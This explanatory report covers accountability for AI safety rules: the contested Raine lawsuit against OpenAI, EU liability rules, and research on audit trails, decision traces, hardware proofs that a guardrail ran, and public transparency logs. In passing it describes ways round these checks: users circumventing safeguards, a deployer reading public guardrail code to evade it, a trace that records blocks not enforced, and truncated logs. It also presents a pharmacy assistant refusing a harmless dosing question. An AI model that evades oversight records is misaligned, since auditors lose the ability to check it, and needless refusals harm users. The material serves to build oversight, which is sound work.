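In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The parents' argument depends on when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's rules, not on which company set them, because OpenAI both makes and runs ChatGPT.

Their amended complaint, filed in October 2025, compares dated versions of the company's published guidance. They allege that in 2022 OpenAI wanted the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before releasing the GPT-4o model that Adam used, OpenAI changed the guidance to have the model stay in the conversation and offer support. In February 2025, OpenAI took the subject off its list of prohibited content and instead told the model to take care in risky situations. The parents say the company deliberately weakened its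 protections to keep people using the product, and that this led to their son's death.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, including by getting around its safety measures. At the end of 2025 the case had not gone to trial, and no judge or jury had ruled on whether the allegations were true.

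The published Model Specs are good evidence for part of the parents' case. Anyone can compare the May 2024 and February 2025 versions, so the parties have little reason to argue about the wording. They can still argue about whether replacing refusal with support for someone in distress is safer, as OpenAI could say, or more dangerous, as the parents contend.

The dates don't show when the model's behaviour changed, because training can lag behind the Spec. An expert also can't delete a sentence from the Spec and rerun the conversations, as she could with a system prompt, because the guidance works through training. She would need versions of the model from before and after the change, along with OpenAI's internal records of what it trained each version to do. Even if the versions clearly behaved differently, the jury would still have to decide whether that difference caused the death.

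### Who would have to do what in the pharmacy case

The table applies these rules to the pharmacy's ordinary assistant in the EU, assuming it isn't high-risk and the pharmacy launches it after 9 December. The last column covers a wrong dose that injures a customer.

| Party | Must it log? | Must it disclose anything? | Could the customer sue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI Act's logging articles don't apply | Model information to the pharmacy; system prompts to the AI Office, if it signed the Code's safety chapter | Yes, if the model was a defective component |
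| Cloud platform | Only if its contract requires it | What its contract requires | Possibly, if its filter was a defective component |
| Pharmacy chain | No, though it would have to keep logs for at least six months if the assistant were high-risk | That the assistant is an AI system; a customer's own data, if she asks | Yes, as manufacturer of the assistant, and perhaps for carelessness under national law |
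| Parent | No | No | Not under the directive, which covers businesses |

If the customer sued, a court could order any of the companies she named to disclose relevant evidence. That makes the directive a stronger source of evidence than the AI Act for this product, but only after an injury. The sixteen-year-old whose question the assistant refused lost a few minutes, so she has no injury to claim for and cannot seek such an order. She could request her own data from the pharmacy, and she might learn which rule blocked her if the log contained a guardrail's name and version. A log of the conversation alone would not identify the rule, even if the pharmacy complied in full.

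## Prototypes: audit trails that cross organisational boundaries

Even if a court obtained the logs of the developer, the platform and the pharmacy, someone would still have to combine them. Each company kept its log independently, and they may use different names for the same model. Researchers have proposed shared formats for such records and ways for outsiders to check them, but so far these are mostly designs and prototypes.

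### Capture, store and use

Ojewale and colleagues proposed the fullest design, a three-layer audit trail, in January 2026. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters attach to the tools a company already uses to train, deploy and run its model. They record relevant events, such as a change to the live settings, in a structured format. The store layer adds each event to the end of a log and links it to the previous one with a hash. In the use layer, auditors check those links, filter events by model or deployment, compare releases and export extracts. The exports can be logged as events too, which leaves a record of who looked at what.

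Every event has the same core fields:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| event_id, timestamp | A unique identifier and the time |
| system, actor | The system involved, and the person or program that acted |
| event_type | For example, a deployment, an approval or a guardrail firing |
| model_id, dataset_id, deployment_id | What the event concerns |
| details | Everything else |
| prev_hash, curr_hash | The links in the chain |
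| sig | An optional signature |

None of these fields is specifically for safety rules. The pharmacy could put a rule's identifier, version and author under "details", but the platform might put the same facts there under other names. The design deals with this through "profiles", which are extra requirements for one sector. For example, a high-risk profile might require a recorded approval before anyone completes a deployment. A health profile could require the name of the party that set each rule.

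People record three kinds of event themselves. An approval authorises something, such as a new model version. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement somebody vouches for, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each event lists its owner, reason and scope, along with any conditions and supporting documents. Because these events share a log with the technical changes, an investigator can see whether an approval came before or after the change it was meant to authorise.

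### Pointing to another company's log

The developer is unlikely to open its log to a pharmacy. Under the design, it can publish a signed pointer instead, which gives the location of one event and a few facts that aren't sensitive. An invented pointer might look like this:

```
store        developer's release log
log_id       releases-2026
event_id     4471
model        m-7.1, replaces m-7
hash         c3d9  (release file, not disclosed)
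statement    "medical policy unchanged"
signed by    developer
```

The pharmacy copies the pointer into its own log. It now knows that the developer replaced the model, and it has a fingerprint of a file it can't read. In a dispute, an auditor who has promised confidentiality can ask the developer for the file and recalculate the fingerprint. If the result is c3d9, it is the file the developer signed for.

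The pointer doesn't show that the medical policy was unchanged. It also doesn't oblige the developer to keep the file or show it to anyone, so the pharmacy needs a contract that does.

### What the software does

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source Python library, llm-audit-trail. It records training runs, datasets and requests to a running model. For each request it stores the response time and fingerprints of the question and answer, with a short preview if the operator wants one. A command-line tool collects the details of an approval, waiver or attestation and writes them to the same file as the other records. Engineers can use a general logging function for other events, such as a changed prompt.

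The library implements only part of the design. Its log is a single file with a plain hash chain and no signatures, so it can't produce signed pointers. The paper's bank and hospital cases are hypothetical, and the sample log came from the library's own example components. The paper demonstrates the library but doesn't test it on a live product that several companies run together.

Replaying the hash chain exposes a simple edit in the middle of the trail, but the library's checker would find no mismatch if somebody deleted the last few entries, because a plain hash chain doesn't protect its end. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate what the software can do when they write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that the trail "has not been altered or truncated".

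The full design includes remedies for this, such as outside timestamps. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a log for models connected to tools. The paper is more careful to say that the log's protection against undetected changes depends on someone preserving and exporting its fingerprints.

### Recording one decision, and who acted

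*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) proposes a more detailed record of a single request. The system surrounds a small language model with checks and makes four decisions: whether to admit the request, how to handle it, whether retrieved documents can support an answer, and whether to release the answer. For each decision it writes a "decision trace" recording the responsibility, the policy that applied, the evidence, the outcome, and context such as the time. It records passes as well as blocks, so a trace could show that a self-harm filter had checked the dose question and let it through.

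"Responsibility" here means one of the four decisions, not an organisation. A sample log entry includes the rule name "block_instruction_override" but no author or version. The deployer controls the configuration that contains all the rules, so Zhou and colleagues had little need to record which party set them. The pharmacy would have to add author and version fields.

Two of their experiments show how an accurate trace could mislead. In one, the system kept recording its decisions to reject requests but stopped enforcing them, and the share of harmful requests it intercepted fell from 81.5 to 54.0 per cent. In the other, the researchers withheld the retrieved documents from the final check, and its accuracy fell from 96.0 to 69.5 per cent as it blocked many more answers. A trace would correctly identify the final check as the stage that blocked those answers, although the fault was the missing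 documents.

SAFESHIELD handled 498 of 600 test scenarios correctly. The traces help locate the stage where each of the other 102 first went wrong, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether human auditors could use them.

Neither design does much to establish who or what is behind the name in the "actor" field. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) begin with that problem in *Who Governs the Machine?*. They report that machine identities, such as those of AI agents and automated workflows, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in large organisations. One approach they describe records every delegation between agents as a separate relationship that others can verify cryptographically. If Novak's coding agent delegated editing the guardrail to a second agent, the record would show the handover, whereas a cloud log might show only a shared role. None of the paper's four listed contributions is an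 experiment, so there are no results to compare with SAFESHIELD's.

### One timeline from three companies

Suppose the developer, the platform and the pharmacy all adopted Ojewale and colleagues' format, with a profile for safety rules. An investigator looking into the teenager's refused question could then assemble this invented timeline:

| No. | Time (2026) | Whose log | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
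| 1 | 2 February | Platform | Self-harm filter f-12 goes live |
| 2 | 3 March | Pharmacy, head office | Approval: M. Osei approves version 4 of the dosing guardrail, which A. Novak publishes |
| 3 | 4 March | Pharmacy, head office | Risk waiver: Osei lets version 4 run without the usual test on harmless questions until 30 April |
| 4 | 5 March | Pharmacy, head office | Novak applies version 4 company-wide |
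| 5 | 20 May | Pharmacy, app team | J. Lind adds "Do not give dosing advice" to the system prompt |
| 6 | 10 November | Developer | Pointer to event 4471: model m-7.1 replaces m-7 |
| 7 | 18 November, 21:40:07 | Platform | Request 88213: filter f-12 finds no match |
| 8 | 18 November, 21:40:07 | Platform | Request 88213: guardrail version 4 blocks the question; model not called |

The last two entries have the same timestamp, but both come from the platform's log, so the chain shows their order. A chain can't do that for entries in different logs. If the pharmacy ran the guardrail on its own servers and its clock was two seconds slow, the guardrail would seem to have acted before the filter. All three companies should keep their clocks synchronised and attach the same request number to everything about one question.

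The timeline gives fairly good answers to the four questions about the refusal:

| Question | Answer | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules were in force? | Filter f-12, guardrail version 4, the dosing line, and whatever caution the developer trained into m-7.1 | Whether the parent had set a restriction, and whether the developer had added a hidden instruction |
| Who set each, and with what authority? | The platform set the filter. Novak published the guardrail with Osei's approval. Lind added the dosing line | Whether anyone authorised Lind, and whether somebody outside the chain had asked Osei for the guardrail |
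| Which one decided the output? | The guardrail | Whether the model would have answered without it |
| Who must answer for it? | The chain, to its customer; within the chain, Osei, for the approval and the waiver | What a regulator or court would make of it |

The waiver is probably the most useful entry. It expired on 30 April, and no test on harmless questions appears after it. From the approval alone, an investigator might have concluded that Osei wanted to block questions about the number on the packet, but the waiver suggests that nobody checked whether the rule blocked harmless questions.

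The pharmacy can fill some of the gaps itself. It can look up the parent's settings, which it should have been copying into the shared log because no parent will log them. It can also test the model without the guardrail to see whether the model would have refused anyway.

If entry 8 had recorded that the guardrail let the question through, the refusal would have come from the model, and the timeline could only have shown the dates of the possible causes.

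### Proving that a guardrail ran

All these answers assume that the entries are true. One way to check some of them is to run the guardrail in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or modify. The hardware can then issue a signed report, called a remote attestation, of exactly which program it loaded. (This is different from the human statements that Ojewale and colleagues call attestations.)

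Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used such reports to prove that a named guardrail had handled a reply:

1. The deployer loads a public program containing the guardrail, and the hardware takes the program's fingerprint.
2. The deployer adds its own assistant, including the system prompt, which stays private.
3. For each reply, the hardware signs a report with the program's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the question and reply.
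4. The user checks the signature, then compares the fingerprints with ones calculated from the published code and the text on her screen.

The researchers simulated cheating by altering the guardrail's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the reply 100 times. The checks caught every change. The protected environment made the guardrails and replies 25 to 38 per cent slower. Each report took about a tenth of a second, which a person chatting would barely notice.

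Such a report identifies a program, but not the person who chose it or the wording of the private prompt. It also may not cover outside services that the program uses. In the content-safety test, the program sent text to Llama Guard 3, a classifier that ran on an outside service. The report showed which code made that call, but the user had to decide whether to trust the service. The classifier also caught only 54 per cent of unsafe texts, so Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the proof as showing that the system is safe.

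*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies the same hardware to services that relay requests to models. It adds that a fingerprint is reassuring only if somebody has audited the source code and can rebuild the identical program from it. Attackers can also sometimes extract secrets from the hardware.

Cloud companies already sell this protected hardware, but the pharmacy can't yet get such a report with an ordinary reply from a rented model. Ansari found in September 2026 that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon Bedrock offered protected execution through its model service. Ansari found no documentation of it from Anthropic or OpenAI, though Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 technical report by Anthropic on the subject. Ansari thinks companies could provide it within two or three years by adapting what they have, if a regulator required it.

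### Public logs

A signed report can't show that a company later deleted an entry. The best working model for detecting such deletions is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

Such a log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single "root" fingerprint covers every entry. To prove that one entry is included, the operator supplies only the fingerprints needed to recalculate the root. For 80 million entries, the recalculation takes about 27 steps, and *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which the proof fits in 3 KB. A second kind of proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

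The pharmacy wouldn't have to publish the entries themselves. In *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), only the root goes on a public blockchain, and the logs stay private. A blockchain isn't essential either. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) suggests that an organisation could keep a signed log internally and periodically deposit a fingerprint of it with an outside service.

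A dishonest operator could show the pharmacy one history and a regulator another. The pharmacy and the regulator could detect this by comparing roots, but someone has to make the comparison regularly. *VCT* (2026), a paper on verifiable chat transcripts, calls it impractical to make all users audit a public log together. Customers would depend on a few professional auditors.

These logs already protect billions of website certificates, but their use for AI rules is still experimental. A prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) records the policy behind each decision and tests whether that record survives a failure. The prototype has no public service or system of outside witnesses.

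A public log can't contain a rule that nobody submitted. The cloud platform could solve this by refusing to activate any guardrail or prompt that lacks a receipt from the log. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* includes a similar check, in which software runs a tool only after verifying a signed description of it.

### The international logging standard

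Companies that want to exchange logs would benefit from a common standard, and one is nearly ready. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC put a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, to a vote in November 2025. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. The European companion, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. Once the European standard is in place, companies that follow it should gain a presumption that they meet the AI Act's logging rules.

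The draft standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the events that trigger a log entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It has headings for user requests, their outcomes and possible attacks, but not for changes to a safety rule. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, says that the draft requires logs to support traceability but doesn't impose a fixed format. The platform and the pharmacy could therefore both follow the standard and still keep logs in incompatible formats. An annex gives a sample data structure, which they could agree to use.

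### Objections

A hash chain does not stop people from making false entries. If Novak records an approval that Osei never gave, the chain will preserve the false record. Requiring Osei's signature would prevent this particular false entry. A second company's record of the same event can also expose a false entry. If a pharmacy falsely claimed its guardrail was off, for example, the platform's log would contradict the claim. But nobody else saw how the developer trained m-7.1, so no other log can contradict the developer's statement about the medical policy. Outsiders could only check that statement by asking both versions of the model the same questions and comparing the replies.

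Signed pointers and protected hardware do much to protect trade secrets. The guardrail proof keeps the pharmacy's prompt private, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies similar hardware to a public body's decisions. The evidence is only as reliable as the reference list of what should be running, which somebody has to keep up to date. A fingerprint can show that an instruction hasn't changed, but not that it was reasonable, so someone with legal authority or a contractual right has to be able to read the text.

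Fingerprints hide users' questions less well than they hide long documents. People tend to ask about painkiller doses in similar words, so anyone with access to the log could calculate fingerprints of likely questions and look for matches. The shared log should therefore contain a random request number and no trace of the wording. Employees' privacy matters too. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* warns that signatures can expose people to coercion, and allows pseudonyms. A pseudonym that the pharmacy can match to a name for a court seems a fair compromise.

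Attackers would learn little from a shared log entry such as "dosing guardrail, version 4, head office". The guardrail proof could help them much more, because it requires the guardrail's code to be public. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious deployer could study the code and build an assistant that gets around the guardrail. A company filtering questions about weapons would have far more reason to worry about this than a pharmacy would.

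For small deployers, the cost depends on how much they want to prove. In Jin and colleagues' test, a machine with protected hardware cost $0.192 an hour and an ordinary one $0.0104, or about $138 and $7.50 over a 30-day month. Most pharmacies could afford the protected machine, but they would need someone who could set it up. A plain audit trail needs no special machine, although ISO/IEC's draft warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. A platform that kept the trail by default would serve small firms best.

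It is harder to stop companies from keeping records mainly to shift blame. The platform's lawyers might make the pharmacy attest that it had tested every guardrail, and head office might make the duty pharmacist approve every release. If something went wrong, their names would be in the log, even if they had lacked the time or information to check anything. Each approval should therefore record what the approver saw and how long she had to check it. A company could still collect signatures for show, but the duty pharmacist would have evidence in her defence. Ojewale and colleagues also worry that logs could be used to justify surveillance of workers.

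### Who would run a shared log

Ojewale and colleagues mention a ledger that a neutral party runs for several organisations. The cloud platform would be the easiest choice to run it because it already handles every request, but it also sets rules of its own and could leave them out of the ledger. A regulator would be more independent, though many people wouldn't want a government office to hold records of their questions about medicines.

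In a simpler arrangement, each company would keep its own log and send a daily fingerprint of it, along with any signed pointers, to an auditor that none of them controls. The auditor would hold no prompts or conversations. It would check that the fingerprints arrived on time and that each log still contained the previous day's entries, and would ask for the underlying records only when somebody complained.

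The pharmacy has a good reason to take part, because under the EU's new liability rules a company that can't show what its product did may lose in court. The platform could use the log to attract customers in health and finance, and large customers could insist on it. The developer has the least to gain, since a customer with a complaint usually goes to the pharmacy first. It would probably publish pointers only if required by law or contract. One pharmacy chain can't force a developer to accept such a contract, but a cloud company that sells the developer's model to thousands of businesses might.
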